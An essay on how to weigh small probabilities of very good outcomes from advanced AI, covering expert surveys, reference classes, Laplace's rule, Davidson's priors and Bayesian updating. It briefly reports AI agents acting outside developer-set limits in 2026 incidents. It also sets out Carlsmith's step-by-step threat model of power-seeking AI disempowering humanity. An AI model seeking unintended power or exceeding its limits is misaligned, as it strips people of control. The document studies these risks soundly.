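# Small Chances of Very Good Outcomes from Advanced AI and How to Decide by Them

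## What a rare favourable outcome is and how a decision uses its probability

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means systems that can do nearly everything people do, at least as well and more cheaply. Forecasts of what such systems would bring range from human extinction to the end of most disease and poverty. A favourable outcome is a result of advanced AI that is much better than its absence. Some writers think every favourable outcome is unlikely, while others expect things to go fairly well and think only the very best futures are unlikely. Under the usual theory of rational choice, both groups should give some weight to even a small chance of a great good in the decisions they face now, such as which research to fund or whether to work for an AI company. How much weight to give it is harder to settle, and depends first on which good they have in mind.

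### Three levels of favourable outcome

The lowest level is survival, meaning that humanity lives through the arrival of advanced AI without dying out or permanently losing control of its future. The definition includes permanent loss of control because survey questions tend to combine it with extinction. For example, the survey series behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, includes a question on the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

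The next level above survival is broad flourishing, in which medicine cures the diseases that now kill people, lives are much longer, and goods are so abundant that nobody goes without. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe roughly this kind of world and call it "common-sense utopia". In their world, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer little.

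The highest level is a near-best future, or eutopia. The same essay defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future achieves at least 90% of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future at least 50%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that common-sense utopia is near-best, although many people would think it is. Such a world could contain a grave flaw that its inhabitants never notice. For example, if digital minds have welfare and people own them and use them as they please, those minds might vastly outnumber humans and live far worse than they could. Or, if total wellbeing is what counts, a civilisation that stays in one solar system might reach less than a billionth of the value of one that fills a galaxy. A reader who thinks freedom and abundance are most of what matters will reject these examples and put the second and third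 levels close together. The distance between the levels is therefore partly a moral question, which no forecast of technology can settle.

A claim about "90% of the value" also needs a unit of value, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define using gambles. On their definition, eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of that other future. This implies that if common-sense utopia falls short of mostly-great, one should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, though they end up thinking that near-best futures are a narrow target.

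### Rare on whose model

A favourable outcome is "rare" if it has a low probability under somebody's model of the future, and these models differ enormously. The word cannot refer to how often the outcome happens, because advanced AI will presumably arrive only once.

Researchers disagree about how likely humanity is to survive advanced AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers survival unlikely. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he calls the death of everyone on the planet the most likely outcome. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Evan Hubinger, a safety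 researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within a decade, an estimate that is the main subject of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

The wider research community is more hopeful. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median answer for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A researcher at that median thinks humanity is nine times as likely to avoid both outcomes as to suffer either. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions, are more hopeful still. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. These estimates are not directly comparable, since some cover a decade and others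 a century or longer, and only some include disempowerment. Even so, Soares and the superforecasters would probably still be far apart if they answered the same question.

Whether broad flourishing counts as a rare outcome depends on how good the outcome must be to qualify. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" was 10%. The summary *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean of 23% for that category and another 29% for "on balance good". On average, respondents therefore gave a good outcome slightly better than even odds, and 68% thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones. Among those who thought bad outcomes likelier, 59% still gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome. For this last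 group, flourishing is a rare favourable outcome, because they expect the transition to go badly but still see a small chance of its going very well. The survey's highest category was "extremely good", so it provides no estimate for a near-best future.

### Credence, odds and expected value

A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.03 in broad flourishing expects it as strongly as she would expect to draw a red ball at random from an urn with three red balls and 97 white ones.

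A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. On most views a near-best future requires survival, so its probability is the chance of survival multiplied by the chance of a near-best future given survival. For example, if the chance of survival is 0.8 and the chance of a near-best future given survival is 0.05, the probability of a near-best future is 0.04. Someone who hears only the 4% cannot tell that survival is likely in this example and that a near-best future is unlikely even if humanity survives. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same distinction between "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it.

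Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A credence of 3% gives odds of 0.03/0.97, or about 1 to 32. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which in this case is about −1.51 in base 10. They spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by less than 0.02, while going from one in a million to one in a hundred changes them by about 4, though both moves are about one percentage point. Log-odds also let us combine evidence by addition. Suppose some news is ten times as probable if flourishing is coming as it is otherwise. The news multiplies the odds by ten, which adds 1 to the log-odds, taking them from −1.51 to −0.51. The credence rises from 3% to about 24%.

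Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. A 3% chance of a benefit worth 35 units, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.03 × 35 = 1.05 units, so someone who maximises expected value would give up 1 unit for it. The break-even probability is 1/35, or about 2.86%. At 2.8%, the expected value is only 0.98 units and she should decline. Nobody can forecast the effects of AI precisely enough to tell 2.8% from 3%. If the benefit is worth 350 units, that difference doesn't affect the decision, because any probability above about 0.3% justifies giving up 1 unit.

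How the units are defined also matters. If they are defined by a person's preferences between gambles, as they are for Moorhouse and MacAskill, then someone who refuses to give up 1 unit for the 3% chance has shown only that the benefit was not worth 35 units to her. If the units count something else, such as years of life, the advice to maximise their expected number is a substantive claim that she may reject. A 3% chance of 35 extra years and a one in 10²⁰ chance of 1.05 × 10²⁰ extra years both come to 1.05 expected years, but few people would treat them as equally good. Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises an absurdly large reward in return, raises the same problem.

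### The outcome, the action and the model

An expected-value calculation needs a probability, and people who argue about AI use three different numbers for it: the probability of the outcome, the change in that probability that an action causes, and their confidence that the model behind the figures is sound. They quote this last number as though it were a forecast.

Suppose an engineer is considering spending a year on a test for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. She puts humanity's chance of survival at 80%. In her model, the test helps if a laboratory adopts it and it catches a dangerous system that nothing else would have caught. If the model is roughly right, her year of work raises the chance of survival by one in 10,000. She gives the model a 1% chance of being roughly right and assumes that her work makes no difference if it is wrong. Her year therefore raises the chance of survival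 by 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.

Her decision depends on that last figure. The 80% chance of survival is nearly the same whether or not she does the work, so multiplying it by the value of survival would credit her with almost everything that everyone else does. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude that survival itself is a one in a million hope because her chance of making the difference is that small. The result also depends heavily on her assumption about the cases where the model fails. If laboratories then took false comfort from the test, and this lowered the chance of survival by about one in a million, the harm would cancel the whole benefit.

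Confidence in a model also changes the probability of the outcome. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for catastrophes, but the algebra is the same for good outcomes. Let X be the outcome and A the claim that the argument behind an estimate is sound. An expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument holds, whereas a decision needs

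P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader gives the report's argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, gives the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If anything, one in a thousand understates the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

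If an argument that gives a probability of one in a billion is flawed, practically any alternative figure is higher, because there is almost no room below it. For ordinary figures, Ord and colleagues grant that a flaw could just as well mean the true probability is lower. A second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because it is less likely that both have failed.

The formula limits how pessimistic an argument can make a careful reader. A reader might meet an argument for doom that leaves survival a one in a million chance. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that survival would then be 50% likely, her credence in survival should be about 2.5%. This is one reason to expect small credences in survival to be a few per cent rather than a few billionths. But nearly all of that 2.5% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a plan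 that relies on the argument being right gains nothing from it.

### How small a figure evidence can support

Probabilities that are all called small can differ by large factors. The right-hand column below shows roughly how much experience it would take to establish each one by observation alone. If an outcome has probability p in each case, a run of 3/p cases without it occurs only about 5% of the time, so such a run is fair evidence that the probability is no higher than p.

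| Chance | Log-odds (base 10) | Cases in a row without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | −1.46 | about 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −3.0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | −6.0 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | −20.0 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

Ordinary evidence can support a probability of 1 in 30. Historians can sometimes collect ninety comparable cases, and others can check the record of a forecaster who often says "3%". Ord and colleagues add that when the reported chance is moderately high, doubts about the argument change it little, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. That holds for solid arguments, but someone who thinks a forecast about AI has only an even chance of being sound, and who would estimate 20% if it were unsound, should revise a reported 3% to 11.5%.

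Estimating a 1 in 1,000 chance from observation takes records of thousands of similar cases, like those hospitals or insurers keep. No such records exist for transitions to advanced AI. A figure of this size for an AI outcome usually comes from multiplying several rougher estimates, and it is no larger than the chance of error that Ord and colleagues think reasonable for a single simple calculation.

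A probability of one in a million is credible when we know the mechanism behind it. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, each ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of matching all six, and we can calculate this from how the draw works without watching millions of draws. The engineer got her one in a million by multiplying two guesses, so it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction without anyone being able to show it.

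An event with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ is so rare that an observer who had run one trial every second since the Big Bang would need over 200 times as many trials to expect to see it once. Only counting possibilities or applying physical law can support a probability this small, as with the chance of guessing a random 20-digit code at the first attempt. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues in its discussion of the Large Hadron Collider that the upper bound on the risk must come mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. Neither counting nor physical law can give a probability for the fate of a society after advanced AI, so anyone who writes down 1 in 10²⁰ has stipulated the number.

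The remaining questions are where a probability can come from when the outcome has no precedent, and how a decision-maker should use that probability if it is small.

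## Estimating from base rates and priors when there is no precedent

No society has gone through the arrival of advanced AI, so there is no record of how often it ends well. Forecasters face a smaller version of this problem with every new restaurant, and they usually handle it with reference-class forecasting. They choose a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and start from how often the outcome occurred in them, called the base rate. If 60 of 100 comparable restaurants closed within five years, a new owner should start from a 60% chance that hers will close in that time, then adjust for how it differs from the others.

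Estimating from base rates works well for plans. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and *The outside view isn't magic* treats this planning fallacy as an almost perfect case for looking at similar projects instead. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), a collection of reference classes for the dangers of AI, cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, whose research found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it.

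Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that a car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is good enough for setting premiums. The problem is harder in politics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, points out that a forecaster could still have classed it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. A forecast of the AI transition is a single prediction, and Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can shrink the problem for someone who makes many predictions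 at once but cannot solve it for a single one.

### Four kinds of precedent

The economist Robin Hanson compares advanced AI with the arrival of farming and of industry. In a 2016 interview, Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One*, he divides the past into three ages of steady growth: foraging, farming and industry. At each change of age, the new economy was doubling at least 50 times faster within one doubling time of the old one. Hanson's comparison is mainly a guide to how fast the next economy might grow, but he also draws a lesson from it about who gains. According to notes of a conversation with him from Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, innovators have mostly won a significant but not decisive advantage, because others copied or complemented their innovations fairly quickly. Even during the Industrial Revolution,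 Europeans needed to trade with the rest of the world, so their innovations spread. If AI follows the same pattern, its benefits should reach well beyond the companies that build it, which is encouraging for broad flourishing.

Whether the earlier transitions were good is less clear. A reader's comment on a Hanson interview at Econlib (2011) points out that early farmers seem to have been shorter and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers. A blog comment is a weak source, but the difficulty is real, because whether farming looks like a success depends on whether we count only the first farmers' lives or also everything it later made possible. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz raises a separate objection, that two transitions in all of human history are too few to establish a series with laws of its own. Ege Erdil replies that nobody can simply assume present growth will continue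 either, so a forecaster needs some model.

A second possible class is powerful technologies whose harms people contained. Freitas-Groff counts past inventions that might have seemed threatening, none of which wiped out humanity, and estimates a 0.6% to 6.3% chance that the next one will, with an average of about 4%. These figures imply that survival is very likely, but they depend heavily on what he assumed before counting, because the count contains no extinctions. They also depend on his own judgment of which inventions would have seemed threatening. An extinction would have left nobody to record it, so the record would show none even if the danger had been considerable. The class is also almost no help in estimating the chance of flourishing, because a technology that doesn't kill everyone may still do little good.

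Sceptics prefer a reference class with a much worse record. They group the idea that AI will soon transform everything with religious and political beliefs in a coming new world, and observe that no such world has come. This class is most relevant to near-best futures, and its record is a fair warning against people who promise them. But sceptics who use it are grouping claims by how they sound and ignoring what might bring the results about. In 1700, the same approach would have grouped a promise to rid the world of smallpox with miracle cures, which had an equally poor record, yet smallpox was eventually eradicated.

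The most worrying comparison is with less capable groups that met more capable ones, especially other animals that met humans. Freitas-Groff calls this analogy common in arguments about superhuman AI. He collects estimates of the share of species that died out because a more capable one arrived. They range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. He adds that the more weight we give this comparison, the more we should worry. But humans have an advantage that mammoths lacked, because AI developers choose how to train their systems. The size of this advantage depends on how well the training works, which we can't estimate from extinction records.

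Taking all his reference classes together, Freitas-Groff puts the prior probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His averages run from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combines the classes. He separately estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources that humans now control, and he thinks the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, lies between the two ranges. Survival is probable on these figures, so anyone who considers it unlikely has to argue from how AI systems work rather than from past cases.

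Narayanan and Kapoor reject these reference classes. They argue that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They are surely right that such classes cannot separate a 1% risk from a 5% one, and that a government would struggle to justify costly restrictions with them. But they object to using these numbers in public policy, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A person choosing a career has to act on some probability, and a rough range from several poor reference classes is better than a number she hasn't checked against any.

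### Laplace's rule of succession

A short record causes a problem even when everyone agrees on the class. If a coin of unknown make has landed heads once in one toss, the observed frequency is 100%, but nobody should be certain of another head. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to handle this. Suppose each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and that before any trials every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the weight on each value of p is proportional to

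pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under those weights:

∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For whole numbers a and b, the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ from 0 to 1 is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. The top integral is therefore (s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)! and the bottom one is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

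(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and then taking the frequency of successes. After one head in one toss, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be a head.

Applied to AI, the rule gives very different answers depending on what counts as a trial and what counts as a success.

| Trial | Success | Record | Laplace's rule |
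|---|---|---|---|
| An economic transition | Life improved for the people who went through it (counting industry but not farming) | 1 in 2 | 2/4 = 50% |
| An economic transition | A near-best future followed | 0 in 2 | 1/4 = 25% |
| A year of AI research | Researchers built human-level AI | 0 in 70 | 1/72 ≈ 1.4% |

These figures are compatible because they are probabilities of different things. The 50% is the chance that the next economic transition improves the lives of those who go through it, and the 25% is the chance that it leads to a near-best future. The 1.4% is the chance that human-level AI arrives in the coming year. It concerns only timing, so quoting it as the chance of a good outcome from AI would be a mistake.

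The 25% is also hard to believe. Neither farming nor industry led to a near-best future, human extinction, a permanent world dictatorship or a world that deliberately gave up technology, so Laplace's rule gives each of these outcomes 25%. With a fifth outcome that excludes the others and has never happened, the probabilities sum to 125%. With so few trials, nearly all of each figure comes from the imaginary success and failure that the rule adds.

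### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson faced a version of this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. He first applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the start of AI research, and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The result also depends on the length of each trial. The ten-year figure drops to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with monthly trials.

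His repair is to replace Laplace's 50% with a more sensible first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success in the first year of trying. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary success in 1/f imaginary trials, where Laplace adds one in two. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(1/f + n).

With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI starts at 0.33% a year, and 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364, or 0.27%. Davidson concludes from this that decades without AGI are weak evidence that it is far off. Someone who already expected AGI to be hard learns little from those failures. On this model, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before work began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

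The result then depends on f, which Davidson estimates from reference classes. He most trusts the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. He also considers technologies that transformed work and society, and technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020, for which too high an f would predict implausibly many breakthroughs per decade. His best data are on notable mathematical conjectures, though he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. An unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for f, with a central value of about 1/300, and describes all the arguments behind it as fairly weak.

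If each year counts as a trial, f = 1/300 gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also tried counting researcher-years or increases in computing power as trials. Both were growing quickly, and the central estimates were 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computing power. His overall estimate, which gave 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

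If no system had met Davidson's definition of AGI by the start of 2026, the number of failed years had risen to 70, and the calendar version with f = 1/300 gives only about 2.6% for the ten years that remain, down from 4.2% in 2021. Over the same period, AI systems learned to write working software and take part in scientific research. The estimate still fell because the framework counts only whether AGI has arrived and excludes all evidence of how close it is. Davidson lists this as a weakness and offers the result as a prior that other evidence should update. In 2021 the excluded evidence was a reason to think the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but it is now a reason to think them too low.

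This method is much harder to apply to how good advanced AI will be than to when it will arrive. A forecast of timing can draw on many years in which researchers have failed to build AGI. There have been no trials of how advanced AI turns out, so n is 0 and the formula returns f, the number the forecaster put in. Counting farming and industry as two failed attempts at a near-best future only lowers the estimate from, say, 1/30 to 1/32. The trials would also differ in kind, because a field that fails to build AGI this year can try again next year, while a civilisation that loses control of its future may get no second attempt.

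Even for timing, the starting number is disputed by a reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's model. The reader objects that a "first trial" at AGI isn't a clear-cut event and cannot have a sensible probability. This objection is stronger when the trial is a whole society's transition. Davidson also concedes that small changes to the definition of AGI would probably not alter his judgements about f. That is tolerable when the definitions differ slightly. But a future with half the value of the best feasible one and a future with 90% of it could differ greatly in probability, so a method that gives both the same f cannot help anyone choose between them.

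A semi-informative prior works better for parts of a good future that researchers are working on year after year. A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggests trying the same prior on "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy each year. Like AGI, that goal has a research field and a growing record of failures. A forecaster could estimate when such a technology might arrive and count it as one part of broad flourishing, but would still need to judge whether a society that had it would use it well.

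### Dividing up the possible outcomes

If the formula returns whatever f we put in, we need another way to choose f. One option is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to several possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. This works for dice because their symmetry is a reason to treat the six faces alike. The future has no such symmetry, so the answer depends on how the forecaster divides it into possibilities.

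The principle of indifference gives each possible outcome equal probability, so a forecaster's estimates depend on how she divides up the future, even when she has learned nothing new about AI. If she divides it into extinction and survival, survival gets 50%. If she divides it into extinction, mere survival, broad flourishing and a near-best future, survival in any form gets 75% and a near-best future gets 25%. Applied to the five categories in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the principle gives 20% to "extremely good", twice the researchers' median answer.

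The problem remains when value is measured on a continuous scale. Suppose a civilisation confined to one solar system is worth 1 unit and one that fills a galaxy is worth a billion. If every amount of value in between is equally likely, there is a 10% chance of reaching at least 90% of the maximum. If every tenfold increase is equally likely instead, so that a future worth between 1 and 10 units is as probable as one worth between 100 million and a billion, that chance is only about 0.5%. Both assumptions are ways of being indifferent between outcomes, but the first gives a probability about 20 times as high.

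Laplace's rule has the same weakness, since it starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. After no successes in two trials, it gives 17%, while Laplace's rule gives 25%. Freitas-Groff used this prior for his threatening inventions. With seven harmless inventions on record, it gives about a 6% chance that the next one causes extinction, and with eighty it gives about 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. Whether similar inventions are grouped together or listed separately can therefore change the answer tenfold. Some theorists instead give simpler hypotheses more weight, or penalise claims that one person can affect enormous numbers of others, but those proposals belong in the discussion of Pascal's mugging.

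A forecaster can still use the principle of indifference responsibly if she divides the possibilities in several reasonable ways and checks whether her decision stays the same. She doesn't need to settle which division is right if her plan makes sense at both 0.5% and 10%, but a plan that makes sense only at 10% depends on an arbitrary choice of division.

### Updating on the news of 2026

Once a forecaster has a prior, she can update it by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio of any new evidence. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the favourable outcome is coming, divided by its probability otherwise. If the prior odds are 1 to 50, or about 2%, and the ratio is 3, the new odds are 3 to 50, which is a probability of 3/53, or about 5.7%. Freitas-Groff recommends starting from a reference class and then handling further arguments in this way.

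The favourable outcome here is a version of broad flourishing in which, by 2100, AI has helped cure most of the diseases that now kill people, and nobody lives in poverty. Two kinds of news from 2026 seem relevant to it. AI systems contributed to new scientific results, and AI agents caused safety incidents by acting outside the limits their developers had set.

The scientific results are some evidence for flourishing, because curing diseases takes a lot of science, but we should also expect them if AI becomes very powerful and things go badly. They count mainly against a fizzle, in which AI never becomes capable enough to transform medicine or anything else. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 2% chance of flourishing. She thinks that if flourishing does not come, there is a 40% chance that the reason is a fizzle and a 60% chance that it is powerful AI used badly or out of control. She also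 thinks results like those of 2026 had a 60% chance of appearing in any world headed for powerful AI, and a 20% chance in a world headed for a fizzle. The probability of the results without flourishing is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results with flourishing divided by their probability without it, which is 0.6/0.44, or about 1.4. This raises her estimate from 2% to 2.7%.

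On these assumptions, no scientific result could give a much higher ratio. Even if a fizzling world could never have produced such results, the ratio would be only 0.6/0.36, or about 1.7. To justify a ratio of 3, she would need to have believed beforehand that, if the world failed to flourish, the chance of a fizzle was at least two-thirds. The exception would be a result that is more likely in a good future than in a bad one with equally powerful AI. A method for checking whether a system is deceiving its developers might qualify, as might a cheap treatment that quickly reached poor countries.

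Safety incidents count only modestly against flourishing. They are evidence that developers cannot yet reliably control their systems, but an early, limited failure may frighten companies and governments into taking more care. Suppose such incidents had a 50% chance of occurring on the way to flourishing, 80% on the way to powerful AI that goes badly, and 30% on the way to a fizzle. The ratio for the incidents alone is 0.5/(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

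It would be natural to multiply 1.4 by 0.83 and conclude that the year's news was slightly good on balance. That would be a mistake, because the two pieces of evidence are connected. The incidents were likelier if AI is going to be powerful, and the scientific results have already made that more probable. Even if the two kinds of news are independent within each of the three kinds of future, the forecaster has to calculate their probability together:

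- on the way to flourishing, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- otherwise, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.312

The combined ratio is about 0.96, so on these assumptions the year's events barely change her estimate, which stays a little below 2%. All the inputs are guesses, and someone who thinks the incidents will provoke a vigorous response could reasonably get a ratio somewhat above 1. A ratio of 3 for the whole year would require much stronger assumptions. She also should not update on such results if she already took them for granted when she set her odds at 1 to 50 in 2025.

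A scientific result that makes AI less likely to fizzle raises the chance that humanity flourishes but lowers the chance that it survives to 2100, because humanity also survives if AI fizzles. Both updates are correct, and they explain why one person can see an announcement as wonderful news while another finds it alarming.

### Outside and inside views

Forecasters take the outside view when they start from a reference class, and the inside view when they reason from how the thing works. Freitas-Groff quotes Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that, with equal intelligence and skill on both sides, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". This is because nearly everyone can explain why their own case is special, including people whose projects ran late, and the base rate already includes those projects. A forecaster who finds good reasons to expect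 an exception should therefore ask how often people with equally good reasons were wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, thinks that this advice fails when the causes behind the record change. His example in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) is Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power over several decades. Engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend. If minds running a million times faster took over the design work, he argues, the old rate would be a poor guide. He says he understands intelligence well enough to predict that progress should speed up, but not by how much. He does not object to extending the trend for a few years while its causes stay the same.

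Commenters on the essay objected, and one pointed out that computers had been helping to design chips for years, but that this had only kept the trend going because each generation of chips is harder to design than the last. Yudkowsky could not easily think of a historical case that would test his kind of reasoning against simple extrapolation. His argument is a good reason to distrust a base rate when the underlying causes change, but it doesn't provide a number to replace it, and a decision about small probabilities needs one.

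The outside view has its own difficulties in this field. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because most innovation consists of many small steps. It is too early to judge that forecast, but it depends on AI being like other innovation, which Yudkowsky disputes. When each side proposes the reference class that suits it, the argument becomes what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff finds this complaint informative but does not think it rules out the approach, because some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* recommends dropping the term, because people use it for so many different practices that it no longer identifies a method.

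Most of the dispute can be restated in terms of odds. Reference classes supply the prior odds, and an argument about how AI works is evidence with a likelihood ratio. That ratio depends on how often people produce equally persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Suppose someone hears a compelling case that AI will bring broad flourishing, but thinks clever people could have produced an equally compelling one half the time even if flourishing were not coming. The likelihood ratio is then at most 2, which raises prior odds of 1 to 50 to at most 2 to 50, a probability of just under 4%. Yudkowsky would presumably say that clear reasoning about causes misleads people far less than half the time, and Hanson that it misleads them at least half the time.

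## Multiplying the steps to a good outcome

Arguments about how AI works usually have several steps, and a common way to get a probability from them is to estimate each step and multiply. Suppose a forecaster thinks broad flourishing requires three things: advanced AI arrives this century, people keep control of it, and its benefits reach nearly everyone. She gives the first an 80% chance. If AI arrives, she thinks there is a 70% chance that people keep control, and if both of those happen, a 50% chance that the benefits spread. The probability of all three is

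P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28.

The formula does not assume that the steps are independent, because each figure after the first already takes the earlier steps as given.

There may also be other routes to the same outcome. For example, a few owners might keep the benefits at first, and a later government might make them share. If the forecaster gives this a 30% chance in futures where people keep control but the benefits do not spread at first, this route adds 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.084, and her total rises to 36.4%. She can add the two figures because the routes exclude each other. If both could happen together, she would have to subtract the chance of that to avoid counting it twice.

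A model is conjunctive if the outcome needs several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out, a conjunctive outcome is at most as probable as its least likely condition, and a disjunctive outcome is at least as probable as its most likely one. Most real outcomes mix the two. If success is conjunctive, failure is disjunctive, because missing any one condition is enough to fail. People who disagree about AI often disagree about whether success or failure is the outcome that needs many conditions.

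### Which outcome needs many steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by seeking power nobody meant them to have. He divided the path into six steps, the last of which was catastrophe. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, gave his own figures for the same steps in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

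| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% |
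| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 80% |
| This destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | 30% |

Carlsmith called his figures unstable. When he tried low and high guesses for the steps, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. This claim is broader than his earlier one, which only covered the period up to 2070.

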